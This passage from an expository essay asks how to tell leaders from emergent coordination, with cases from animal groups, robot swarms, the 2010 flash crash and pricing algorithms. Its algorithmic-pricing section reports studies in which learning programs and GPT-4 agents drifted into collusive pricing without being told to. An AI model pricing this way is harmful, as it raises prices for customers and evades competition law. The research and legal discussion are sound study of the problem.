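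The baboons were more likely to follow when several others had set off in the same direction, and they did not prefer to follow dominant animals. When others set off in two directions, followers went between the two if they were close together and chose one if they were far apart. The baboons adjusted their movement to that of the larger party, as *Individual-level movement bias leads to the formation of higher-order social structure* notes in its summary of the study. The same happened in Couzin and colleagues' model of informed minorities, in which no member counts the others.

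A later study of baboons, *Both Nearest Neighbours and Long-term Affiliates Predict Individual Locations During Collective Movement*, found that the nearest four to six animals best predicted where a baboon would be up to ten minutes later. Beyond ten minutes, its long-term companions were better predictors. *Habitat and social factors shape individual decisions and emergent group structure* (Strandburg-Peshkin, Farine and colleagues, 2017) combined the baboons' tracks with a three-dimensional map of their habitat and found that they tended to use roads and avoid dense vegetation. Some apparent following may therefore be two baboons taking the same easy path. But the best predictor of where a baboon went was where other members of the troop had recently been, which a preference for roads would not fully explain.

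*Compromise or choose* describes a test of whether wild vulturine guineafowl follow the baboons' rule about compromising or choosing. These large, ground-living birds also move in stable groups. Like the baboons, they took a middle course between similar directions and sided with the majority when the directions differed widely. Any bird could start a movement, although the others followed males more readily than females.

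Rank matters more in some other groups. In Namibia, Andrew King and colleagues set out food for wild chacma baboons in patches that a dominant male could keep largely to himself. The troops still followed the dominant male there, although most members got little to eat. *Coordination during group departures and progressions in the tolerant multi-level society* reports that adult Guinea baboons of either sex can start a departure, and contrasts them with hamadryas baboons, whose males dominate such decisions. The Kenyan result is good evidence that animals with dominance ranks can share decisions, but not that baboons in general do so.

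An animal may also influence one part of a decision and not another. *Disentangling influence over group speed and direction reveals multiple patterns of influence* tracked five groups of meerkats and measured influence over speed and direction separately. The two often went together but differed considerably in some animals. Dominant females had the most of both. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* used divers' footage of 13 hunts in which an octopus and several kinds of fish searched a reef together. The fish, mainly goatfish, explored and so influenced where the group went, while the octopus influenced whether and when the group moved, partly by staying where it was. Looking only for the first animal to move would have missed the octopus's influence.

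### Why being in front is weak evidence

Animals at the front often have more influence. Among Nagy and colleagues' pigeons, the correlation between a bird's influence and how far forward it flew was 0.86, and influential meerkats also spent more time in front. But starlings start turns from the side of the flock, and a sheepdog drives sheep from behind. A pigeon has a field of view of about 340°, so it can respond to birds behind it as well as ahead.

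Animals can also be in front for reasons unrelated to leading. Fast fliers, for example, get there because of their speed. *Group decision-making in chacma baboons* points out that animals at the front of a moving group may reach food first, while the middle may give the young the best protection from predators. *Coordination during group departures* adds that many primates have habitual routes, so there may be little left to decide once a group has set off. An animal at the front an hour later may just be following a path the whole group knows.

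The correlation among the pigeons is weaker evidence of leadership than it looks, because position in the flock and directional delay are not independent measures. If the birds turned at landmarks, those in front would turn first, and directional delay would rank them highest. The correlation of 0.86 would then show only that birds in front reach places before birds behind them.

### Testing the method before the animals

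Garland and colleagues argue that an analyst should decide which kind of leadership to look for before choosing a method. They call leadership *structural* when it comes from rank or age, *informed* when it comes from knowledge, and *emergent* when it comes only from how the animals interact. A pigeon that leads because of its rank could fly the same track as one that leads because it knows the way. They therefore think it may be impossible to identify informed leadership accurately from the group's movements alone.

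They also set out three choices that every analyst makes, knowingly or not. One is which variable to analyse, such as position, heading or speed. The meerkat results show that this choice can change which animals appear influential.

Researchers must also choose a timescale, including the delay over which one animal's action could affect another. If the delay is too short, the others have not yet responded. If it is too long, the response is over and all the animals seem to have much the same random influence. In *Inferring social influence in animal groups across multiple timescales*, Sridhar, Davidson and colleagues (2023) found that in both pigeons and a species of fish, influence was spread fairly evenly over short periods, but a few animals had far more than the rest over longer ones. Someone who analysed only one timescale could have described the same flock as egalitarian or as led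 by a few, depending on which they chose.

The analyst must also choose which animals count as the group. In the Kenyan study, some troop members had no collars. If an uncollared baboon set off and two collared ones followed at different speeds, the uncollared baboon would act as the hidden signal Z, and the faster follower would look like the leader.

Garland and colleagues therefore want researchers to try their methods first on toy models, which are simulated groups whose leaders the researchers have chosen. They supply a basic flocking model and ways of adding each kind of leader to it. In one example, each member follows only the next one in a chain, but swerves to avoid colliding with any of the others. According to Garland and colleagues, an analyst who applied transfer entropy or causation entropy to this group would conclude that every member leads every other. In a group of ten,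 that would be 90 links instead of nine. The extra links would reflect real effects of the animals on one another, but these effects come from avoiding collisions rather than from following.

A toy model could also help researchers interpret the pigeon recordings. In one simulated flock, each bird would turn at the bends of a road and ignore the others. In a second, each bird would copy the one ahead after a fixed reaction time. Directional delay analysis would show a hierarchy in both flocks, but the delay would depend on the distance between birds only in the first. There, a bird five metres behind another would turn 0.33 seconds after it, and a bird ten metres behind would turn 0.65 seconds after it. Researchers could look for this difference in existing recordings, although the pigeons' GPS positions were accurate only to one or two metres, which would blur the comparison for birds flying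 close together.

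## Experiments that remove, add or replace group members

A recording shows what the members of a group happened to do. An experimenter who changes what one member does can see whether the others then behave differently. In the hidden-signal example, animal Y made each of X's moves one step later, although neither responded to the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that separates what an observer sees in such a case from what an experimenter would find:

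P(Y goes right | X goes right) = 1

P(Y goes right | do(X goes right)) = 1/2

"Do" means that someone pushes X to the right regardless of the signal. Y still follows the signal, which points right half the time, so pushing X does not affect Y. If Y copied X instead, both probabilities would be 1. A recording of X and Y, however long, gives only the first probability.

To measure how pushing X affects Y, it is safer to decide when to push by tossing a coin than by eye, because an experimenter choosing by eye might be reacting to the same signal as the animals. The push must also affect Y only through X. A diver who chases one fish to the right may frighten its neighbours directly.

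### Robots among cockroaches

American cockroaches rest together in dark places. Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007), in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, put groups of 16 in a round arena one metre across, with two shelters each big enough for the whole group. In some trials, they replaced four cockroaches with four small robots. They wrapped the robots in paper carrying the cockroaches' scent, at the same strength as on a live insect.

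In their model, no cockroach compares the shelters. Each one wanders about, enters a shelter by chance, and stays longer if the shelter is dark or has others in it. It leaves at the rate

*Q* = θ / (1 + ρ((*x* + β*r*)/*S*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

where *x* cockroaches and *r* robots are in the shelter and *S* is the number it can hold. θ is the highest rate of leaving, which is greater in a lighter shelter. β is the number of cockroaches that one robot counts as, and ρ and *n* set the effect of company.

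A made-up example shows how a few robots could matter. Let *S* = 16, ρ = 64, *n* = 2 and β = 1, and let θ be 1 per minute in the light shelter and 0.5 per minute in the dark one. With two cockroaches in each shelter, a cockroach stays for an average of two minutes in the light one and four in the dark one. If four robots join the two cockroaches in the light shelter, the average stay there rises to ten minutes. Cockroaches that wander in are then likely to stay, which makes the shelter even more attractive.

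Without robots, the groups settled on one shelter in 22 of 30 trials, and chose the dark one in 73 per cent of those. Halloy and colleagues then programmed the robots to prefer the light shelter. The mixed groups chose the light shelter 61 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for cockroaches alone. In the other 39 per cent, the robots ended up in the dark shelter with the cockroaches, because their program also made them respond to the presence of others. The robots influenced the choice more than the insects they replaced, but they did not control the group.

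The mixed groups differed from the others both in containing robots and in what those robots preferred. An experiment with two equally dark shelters helps to separate the effect of the robots' presence from that of their preference. In that experiment, the robots shared the cockroaches' preference, and the mixed groups made a clear choice in 28 of 30 trials, so the robots' presence did not stop the groups from choosing. A closer comparison would test robots that prefer the dark with unequally dark shelters.

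Adding members shows what a group would respond to, but not what it normally responds to. Four robots with an unusual preference shifted the group's choice, but that doesn't mean ordinary cockroach groups contain four such insects. The result can also depend on group size. In 2008 Ashley Ward and colleagues moved replica fish through a tank of sticklebacks. A single replica strongly influenced a lone stickleback, but when the replica's route looked dangerous, groups of four or eight largely ignored it until a second replica joined it. An experimenter who tested these groups with only one replica might have concluded that they didn't follow others at all.

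### Scouts and the queen in a honeybee swarm

When a honeybee colony divides, the old queen and thousands of workers leave the hive and cluster on a nearby branch. Scouts search for a new home and dance to indicate the direction and distance of the sites they have found. Eventually the whole swarm flies to one of them. Seeley, Morse and Visscher (1979), in *The Natural History of the Flight of Honey Bee Swarms*, estimated how many bees know the way. They painted a dot on 143 bees that danced for a nest box, then found that about 29 per cent of the bees visiting the box had dots. That implies that roughly 495 of the swarm's 11,000 bees, or slightly under 5 per cent, visited the box.

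Biologists had two explanations for how a few scouts guide the rest of a honeybee swarm. The scouts might release scent at the front of the swarm, or they might show the way by flying through it at high speed. Beekman, Fathke and Seeley (2006), in *How does an informed minority of scouts guide a honeybee swarm*, tested the first explanation by painting over the scent glands of every worker in three swarms of about 4,000 bees. This blocked one way of communicating while leaving every bee in the swarm. In three control swarms, they painted the bees' backs instead.

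All three swarms with sealed glands flew straight to a box 270 metres away. They took about 17 minutes on average to go inside, compared with 9 for the control swarms. The scent therefore helps bees find the entrance, but a swarm can find its way across a field without it. The sealed swarms also flew somewhat slower. One of them had a strong headwind, and with so few swarms the experiment could have missed a small effect of scent on speed.

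The evidence for streaking comes from recordings. Beekman and colleagues photographed bees flying at more than 9 metres per second through swarms whose top speed was 2 to 3 metres per second. They acknowledged that the ideal test would compare swarms whose scouts could streak with swarms whose scouts could not. Seeley and Chilcott, in *Flight Guidance Mechanisms Of Honey Bee Swarms*, describe a later video study in which the fastest bees were heading for the new home, but some of those bees may have been followers chasing a scout. Radar tracking has also shown scouts streaking, but only two of those scouts belonged to a swarm that reached its destination. Streaking is the likelier explanation, though nobody in these studies prevented scouts from doing it.

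In *Moving without a purpose*, Makinson and Beekman changed the timing of take-off instead. They scraped eight honeybee swarms off their boards and into the air before the scouts had finished choosing a site. None reached a nest box, and the three that moved off went only 5 to 10 metres. Scraping might have disrupted the swarms, so they did the same to two others after the scouts had begun the loud piping that precedes take-off. Both reached a box. If timing made no difference, the probability that the two successful swarms out of ten would be exactly these two is 1 in 45.

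Makinson and Beekman suggest that a scout acts as a guide only after finding enough other scouts at its site. This would explain why one swarm failed even though its scouts were dancing for a single box. But the piping also prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles, so the early swarms may have been too cold to fly far. The researchers reply that bees unable to fly would have dropped to the ground, and that the weather was often well over 30°C. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker because their figures for the eight early flights range from 19 to 35°C, with only one above 30°C.

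Removing the queen disrupts a honey bee swarm, which seems to support the common assumption that she leads it. TIME's *Entomology* reports James Simpson's observation that bees in a cluster without a queen soon desert to other colonies unless she returns. *Queen Finding by Swarming Honey Bees* (Boch, Mautz and Morse, 1972) describes workers searching for a lost queen and flying back and forth between her and the cluster, where their movements stimulate the other bees to take off. Seeley and colleagues found that a swarm needs its queen to fly to a new home, although the workers begin moving in before she does.

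The queen does not choose the swarm's new home or lead the others to it. *Undergraduate research shows leaderless honeybee organizing* (2007), a university press release, describes observations by Andrew Pierce, Lee Lewis and Stanley Schneider in which workers mostly ignored the queen in the cluster until it was time to leave. They then piped at her repeatedly, which seems to be a signal to fly. These observations show only that the piping came before her flight, but they fit the other evidence that the workers decide when to go.

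The swarm cannot do without the queen, but she does not direct it. The scouts share that job, and the swarm could probably do without any one of them. If a controller must be an individual, the swarm has none. Together, though, the scouts come close to being a controller, because they direct the other bees and the swarm cannot reach a chosen site without them. This may be why specialists describe the same species so differently. Schneider called honeybee colonies "totally de-centralized", while *An oligarchy of nest-site scouts triggers a honeybee swarm's departure* (Rangel, Griffin and Seeley, 2010) counts colony migration among the activities that can have centralised control, because a small, well-informed minority decides when to leave the hive.

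### Robots and drones

The control structure of a robot group is known because engineers built it. In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal had 1,024 small robots called Kilobots arrange themselves into shapes such as a star and a letter K. Each Kilobot is about three centimetres across, moves on vibrating legs, and exchanges infrared messages with others a few body-widths away. The robots moved around the edge of the crowd, calculated their positions from their distances to robots whose positions were already established, and stopped when they had filled their part of the shape. This took about 12 hours, during which no computer or person directed them.

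The Kilobots still depended on the experimenters, who gave every robot the same program, including a picture of the finished shape. The experimenters also placed four "seed" robots by hand to mark where the shape should begin and which way it should face. The star was not emergent in the sense used here, because every robot had a plan of it, but no controller directed the robots as they formed it. Removing the seeds at the start would have prevented the star from forming, so by a removal test they would have counted as leaders. But they stayed where they were and only gave the other robots a reference point.

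In 2018, Gábor Vásárhelyi, Tamás Vicsek and colleagues flew a flock of 30 drones outdoors. Each drone found its own position by satellite, exchanged positions and speeds with nearby drones by radio, and calculated its own course. The rules, which the researchers had tuned in simulations, made each drone keep its distance from its neighbours, match their motion, and avoid obstacles and the boundaries of the flying area. No drone stored a plan of the flock's turns, so this flock is much more like Reynolds's boids than the Kilobots.

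A drone light show can look just as spontaneous. Intel's display for the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 drones. Animators typically design the sequence on a computer, and software works out a path for every drone. Drones that follow paths loaded before take-off have no controller, like the preset lamps, but a ground computer that sends them each new position as they fly is a controller.

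Suppose an animator simulated a flock of boids, saved their paths, and had show drones fly them. Spectators would see the drones bunch up, turn together and split around an obstacle, exactly as the simulated boids had done. They couldn't tell by watching that the drones were not responding to one another, but they could find out by pushing one off course. In a flock with local rules, the neighbours would adjust to the displaced drone. In the show, it would return to its own path while the others kept to theirs, unless the makers had added a collision-avoidance system.

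### When a removal test misleads

A group can carry on after losing a real leader because another member takes over. Ant colonies also replace ordinary workers this way. Daniel Charbonneau and colleagues (2017) removed the most active workers from colonies of a small rock ant, and within a week previously inactive ants had become active in their place. An experimenter who compared the colonies' total activity before the removal and a week later might have concluded that the removed ants had done nothing important.

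A standby clock in lamp 2 would have the same effect in the row of lamps. Suppose it starts after three missed pulses. When the observer removes lamp 1, the row goes dark for a few seconds and then flashes in step again. An observer who doesn't look until a minute later will wrongly conclude that lamp 1 did not control the others. Watching from the moment of removal would help, but if the spare starts very quickly, there might be no visible gap. The observer could also remove lamp 2, but another lamp may also have a spare clock.

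A better follow-up is to leave the suspected leader in place and briefly change what it does. In the row that lamp 1 controls, delaying its clock by a fifth of a second makes all the lamps flash late together. The spare clock does not take over, because lamp 1 is still sending pulses. In the adjustment row, only lamp 1 would be late at first.

The opposite mistake is to infer that a group had a leader because it breaks down after losing a member that connected the others. For example, 11 robots could agree on a heading by averaging, as in Vicsek's model, with two groups of five too far apart to exchange messages except through robot 1, which averages like the rest. If the experimenter removes robot 1, the two groups drift onto different courses. Robot 1 then seems to have been in charge, although it only connected them.

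To settle this, the experimenter can replace robot 1 with a repeater, a device that passes messages between the two groups but sends none of its own. If the robots stay together, they needed the connection, not direction from robot 1. The table compares the results for four possible arrangements, assuming a standby takes over when the leader's own commands stop.

| Role of robot 1 | Remove it | Replace it with a repeater | Turn it briefly |
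|---|---|---|---|
| Only leader | The others lose their common course | The others lose their common course | The others turn with it |
| Leader with a standby | The others pause, then continue | The others pause, then continue | The others turn with it |
| Link between two groups, no leader | The two groups drift apart | The others stay together | The others shift slightly and draw it back |
| Ordinary member, no leader | The others continue | The others continue | The others shift slightly and draw it back |

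A similar replacement would show what the queen bee contributes to a swarm's flight. Airborne bees detect her by her scent, so an experimenter could remove her and send the scent along with the swarm. If the swarm still flew to the site its scouts had chosen, that would show that it needs her scent but does not depend on her decisions.

If an experimenter turns robot 1 to test whether it leads the group, the turn has to be brief. Jadbabaie and colleagues' analysis implies that a group whose members average their headings will eventually align with a member held permanently on one heading. Keeping robot 1 on a fixed course for long enough may therefore make it the leader, even if it wasn't one before.

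When many members share the lead, as the scouts do, removing or turning one would probably have no visible effect. The experimenter would have to remove scouts in increasing numbers and compare the results with those of removing equal numbers of other bees. If the swarm lost its way after losing 400 scouts but not after losing 400 ordinary workers, the difference could not be due to the swarm's smaller size.

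None of these tests would reveal a controller outside the group, such as the ground computer in some drone light shows. An investigator would have to trace the radio signals or read the files on the drones to find it.

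## Investigations of trading and pricing algorithms

Market investigators can examine exchanges' records of every trade and question the traders, but they cannot rerun the day with one trader removed. American regulators used both records and interviews to investigate the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell 5 to 6 per cent in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about a quarter of an hour, with no news to explain either movement.

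### One large sale

The fall of May 6, 2010 began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index that were worth about $50,000 each. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their explanation that September in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main passage. At 2.32 p.m., with prices already unsettled, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before prices reached their lowest point.

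A program like this sells faster when other people trade more. Before 2.45 it sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute, 9 per cent of the 30,000 traded. If other traders had passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubled, it would have sold 5,400 a minute, even though nobody had become keener to own them. Something similar happened when the price was near its lowest. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the finding that fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.

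Prices and volumes alone gave the regulators little reason to blame the sale. Berman (2010), an SEC official, pointed out in a speech about the investigation, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, that half the 75,000 contracts were sold after 2.45, while the price was recovering. The order book, which lists offers to buy and sell not yet taken up, was more revealing. Offers to buy covered about 100,000 contracts in the morning, 15,000 by 2.40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. The CFTC's second-by-second analysis suggested that the sale had changed other traders' behaviour, and that this effect took some minutes to spread. The delay would explain why the price did not follow the sale closely, but it also makes the explanation harder to refute, since a delayed effect could fit many price movements.

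The same company had sold 75,000 contracts on an earlier day without causing a crash, so a sale of this size was not enough by itself to cause one. The earlier sale took more than five hours and used programs that took account of price and time. The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the company said that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract on the day of the crash and had not intended to disrupt the market. Even if the crash would not have happened without its sale, the company was not a controller, because it did not direct the other traders.

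### The trader in London

In April 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. According to Fortune (2015), this was the first time US regulators had alleged that manipulation contributed to the crash. They accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand.

CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes the program Sarao used. It typically placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the best offer, and moved them whenever the market moved, so that hardly anyone could accept them. On the day of the crash it ran for more than four hours, and its orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell, but only 81 of the contracts it offered were sold.

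Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book. His admissions are good evidence of what he did and why, but weaker evidence of how the market responded, because he was in no better position to know that than anyone else. He also had a strong reason to settle. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that the original 22 counts carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. After he helped the government identify other market cheats, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

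The timing of his orders counts against the idea that they drove the crash. He cancelled the program's orders at 2.40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall. This resembles a removal test, and the market kept falling without the orders. It doesn't clear him completely, because buyers his orders had already driven away might not have returned in time. He also admitted manipulating the market on at least 11 other days, none of them known for a crash like this one, so spoofing alone was not enough to cause one.

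Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same main title, thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They reconstructed the order book to the millisecond and found that imbalances far from the current price had little or no relationship to later price movements. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, the CFTC's expert, Terrence Hendershott, had concluded that the spoofing program contributed to the imbalance and to the conditions that drove buyers away. Both sides accept that the imbalance existed and that Sarao's orders could have added to it, but they disagree about whether it mattered. Aldrich and colleagues' statistics make a large effect doubtful, but they acknowledge that some trading programs may have been watching for such imbalances, and nobody can now rule this out.

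### How the fast traders reacted

Seven weeks after the crash, a survey found that over 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers blamed over-reliance on computers and high-frequency trading. They were blaming a whole class of traders, not a central controller.

Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the CFTC, examined what the fast traders did. They used records that identified the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade, across more than 15,000 accounts. They focused on the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day without holding many contracts. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the price hit its lowest point, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier in the decline.

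On the three previous days, these accounts had made 34 per cent of the sales in which the seller accepted a waiting offer to buy. In the last 100 contracts before a price drop, their share was 55 per cent. They were quick to take the last few offers at one price before the market moved to the next. In an earlier version of the paper, dated May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues argue that this habit only speeds up small price changes on a calm day but makes a fall worse when nearly everyone is selling. The relationship between the fast traders' holdings and prices hardly changed during the fall. They seem to have traded as usual, with an unusual result because of what everyone else was doing. The earlier version concludes that fast traders "did not cause" the crash but contributed to it.

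Another estimate also suggests that the sale did not cause the fall in prices alone. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, used a formula based on ordinary share sales to predict that the sale would lower prices by 0.61 per cent. Prices actually fell by 5.12 per cent, more than eight times as much. They suggest that the speed of the selling may explain part of the difference.

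The regulators' account is therefore compatible with Kirilenko and colleagues' account. The sale was probably the trigger, and traders' reactions to it and to one another amplified the fall. But the two accounts are not independent, because the regulators relied partly on the first draft of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper. Sarao's spoofing could also have made the market more fragile beforehand, but the trading records cannot show whether it did, because they leave out orders that nobody accepted, which included nearly all of his. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a third paper titled *The Flash Crash*, propose that the fall was also amplified by a breakdown in the buying and selling across markets that normally keeps their prices in line.

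The closest thing to an experiment came at 2:45:28, when the exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, although the fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. This suggests that the fall depended more on the traders' reactions than on the sale alone. However, Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a related fund had been arriving later and later, and that the data service began marking them as late shortly after the pause. They could not tell whether the pause or the marking helped the recovery. Berman's interviews suggest that it was the pause, since most of the firms that normally stood ready to trade said they got their prices directly from the exchanges.

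### Prices set by learning programs

In the flash crash, trading programs helped drive prices down. Competition authorities also worry about programs that keep prices up. Rival shops may raise their prices together because they have agreed to, because they take advice from the same firm, because each watches the others' prices, or because of a common cause such as higher fuel prices.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello (2020) studied the case in which each seller tracks the others' prices. In their main simulation, two programs sold competing products and repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each received only the previous round's prices and its own profit. They could not exchange messages, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

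Each program chose among 15 prices, so there were 225 possible pairs of previous prices. For each pair *s* and each price *p* it might charge next, the program kept a score *Q*, an estimate of its profit from then on. After each round, it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) · old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α · (profit + δ · best score available next)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. For example, let α be 0.15 and δ be 0.95. If the old score is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best score available next is 5.2, the new score is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. The program usually charged the price with the highest score. It sometimes tried a price at random, but did so less and less often.

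Each product cost 1 to make. Sellers who each considered only the current round would have charged about 1.47 and earned 0.22 each. A single owner of both products would have charged about 1.92 and earned 0.34 on each. In a typical version of the experiment, the programs' profits ended up about 85 per cent of the way from 0.22 to 0.34.

High prices could mean only that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their old prices. Such a response can make undercutting unprofitable. If both charge 1.92 and one drops to 1.66, it earns 0.41 in that round, about 0.07 more than before. If both then charge 1.47 for just one round, it earns about 0.11 less than it did when both charged 1.92. The high prices were emergent because they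 depended on each program's response to the other, and neither program directed the other. However, the researchers had made this possible by letting the programs remember the last round.

The most obvious objection is that the programs learned very slowly, needing about 850,000 rounds on average. A shop that changed its price once a day would take more than 2,300 years to complete that many rounds, and one that changed it every minute would take over a year and a half. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face a rival it had not trained against. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn (2022) found that collusion tended to break down when they moved trained programs to new settings.

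The result also depends on the kind of program. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that prices can be much closer to competitive levels if programs also work out what they would have earned at prices they did not charge. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that some apparently collusive prices arise because programs stop experimenting too soon. The forced price cut is evidence that this does not fully explain Calvano and colleagues' result, but a simulation that reports only high prices provides no such evidence. High prices are also harder to sustain with more sellers. In Calvano and colleagues' tests, the figure of 85 per cent fell to 64 with three sellers and 56 with four.

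Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the effect in German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, as one would expect if the programs were responding to each other. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) largely removed the objection about speed by replacing the learning programs with language models. They used GPT-4 in a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. Each model received recent prices and profits, and its own notes from earlier rounds. Its instructions were to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices rose above competitive levels within 300 rounds. They rose less when the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more units.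 Without this reminder, the models' notes referred more often to avoiding price wars.

These models had been trained on a great deal of text about business before the first round, so the simulation does not show how they came to price this way. Both sellers also used the same model, and two copies may make similar choices because of their shared training. An experimenter can separate this effect from a response to the rival by again forcing one seller to cut its price. Simulated customers with fixed habits are still far simpler than a real market, whichever program sets the prices.

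### RealPage and the landlords

The American company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that it collected confidential information from competing landlords, including the rents tenants actually paid, and used it to recommend rents to all of them. According to the complaint, RealPage pressed landlords to accept the recommendations, and some features of the software made rents slower to fall than to rise. One landlord quoted in the complaint called the arrangement "classic price fixing". In January 2025 the department added six large landlords as defendants.

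The mechanism alleged in the RealPage case differs from the one in Calvano and colleagues' simulation. In the simulation, each program had access only to public prices and its own profits. In the RealPage case, a single company allegedly acted as a common hub, using each competitor's private data to advise the others.

RealPage answered that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did, that the software sometimes recommended lower rents to fill empty flats, and that a housing shortage had driven rents up. The shortage would be a common cause, and it certainly affected many cities. The acceptance rate is less informative than either side suggested. If a landlord would have charged $1,900, receives a recommendation of $2,000 and settles on $1,960, this counts as a rejection, even though the recommendation raised the rent by $60. If the landlord would have charged $2,000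 anyway, it counts as an acceptance, even though the software made no difference.

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared buildings that used pricing software with buildings that did not. Landlords who used it raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times, which suggests that the software helped them respond to demand. But rents fitted a model of coordination better than one of independent pricing. The researchers estimated the average cost to tenants at about $25 a month, a figure that depends on their model of how landlords would otherwise have competed.

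In October 2025, tenants who had brought a separate class action announced settlements worth more than $141 million with Greystar, the largest US apartment manager, and other property companies. The Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage the following month. It would bar the software from using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage would accept a monitor but pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing. These settlements did not establish whether the landlords had agreed to raise rents.

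State legislatures have gone further. New York restricted rent-setting software from December 2025, and RealPage challenged the law as a violation of free speech. Since January 2026, California has prohibited both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade and coercing others to follow the algorithm's recommendations.

The proposed settlement could also provide a test of whether private data kept rents high. If it did, rents in the affected buildings should fall after the software stops using that data, relative to rents in similar buildings whose landlords never used the software. Researchers would need this comparison because a change in the housing shortage would affect both groups.

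### Agreement, hub and parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Competitors who agree on prices break it even if they use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with other sellers and writing code to apply them.

Competitors do not break section 1 by raising prices after merely watching one another. One reason is that firms also watch and match their rivals in a competitive market. Another is that a court would struggle to design a remedy. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely responses when setting a price. Richard Posner disagreed a few years later, arguing that sellers who keep prices high by anticipating one another have in effect reached an agreement,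 and that penalties could deter them. The best argument for Posner's view is that customers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers explicitly agree, but the courts have mostly followed Turner.

Competitors that share an intermediary may or may not have an agreement with one another. If each separately signs a contract with the same adviser, there may be several agreements with the adviser but none among the competitors. Lawyers compare this to a wheel with a hub and spokes but no rim, where the rim is an understanding among the competitors that they will all go along. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors demanding higher ticket prices at other cinemas showing their films. Every letter named all eight, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand. A distributor that accepted it alone would have risked losing business.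 The US Supreme Court allowed a lower court to infer an agreement from these facts, though nobody had produced a message between the distributors.

Knowledge was also important in *Eturas* (2016), which concerned a Lithuanian booking system whose operator announced a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that travel agencies that knew of the announcement and did not distance themselves from it could be presumed to have colluded. Proof that the operator had sent the message was not enough to show that an agency had read it.

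Evidence of parallel prices is therefore not enough to establish an agreement. In *Twombly* (2007) the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs to also allege facts that suggest one. Messages between competitors are the clearest evidence. Courts also consider whether each firm's actions would have been against its interests unless the others did the same, and whether a change in costs or demand would explain the prices. If an intermediary was involved, they can examine what data it passed on and what each client knew about the others.

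Hotels in Las Vegas used shared pricing software too, but in 2024 a judge dismissed a claim against them because the complaint did not show that they had agreed to follow its recommendations or that the software pooled their confidential data. In 2025 an appeals court held that the hotels' separate licences for the software did not themselves restrain trade. The same year, a California judge ruled in favour of Yardi, which also sells rent-setting software, after evidence from its source code indicated that the software did not use one client's confidential data to advise another.

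Access to the code may also help with programs that have no hub. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing programs that punish a rival for cutting its price. An investigator could feed a program invented prices and see how it responds, much as Calvano and colleagues did. But a program built only to compete will also cut its price when a rival does, so Harrington's test would have to distinguish a cut that wins back customers from one that makes sense only as a way to restore the high price later.

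## Laboratory experiments with groups of language models

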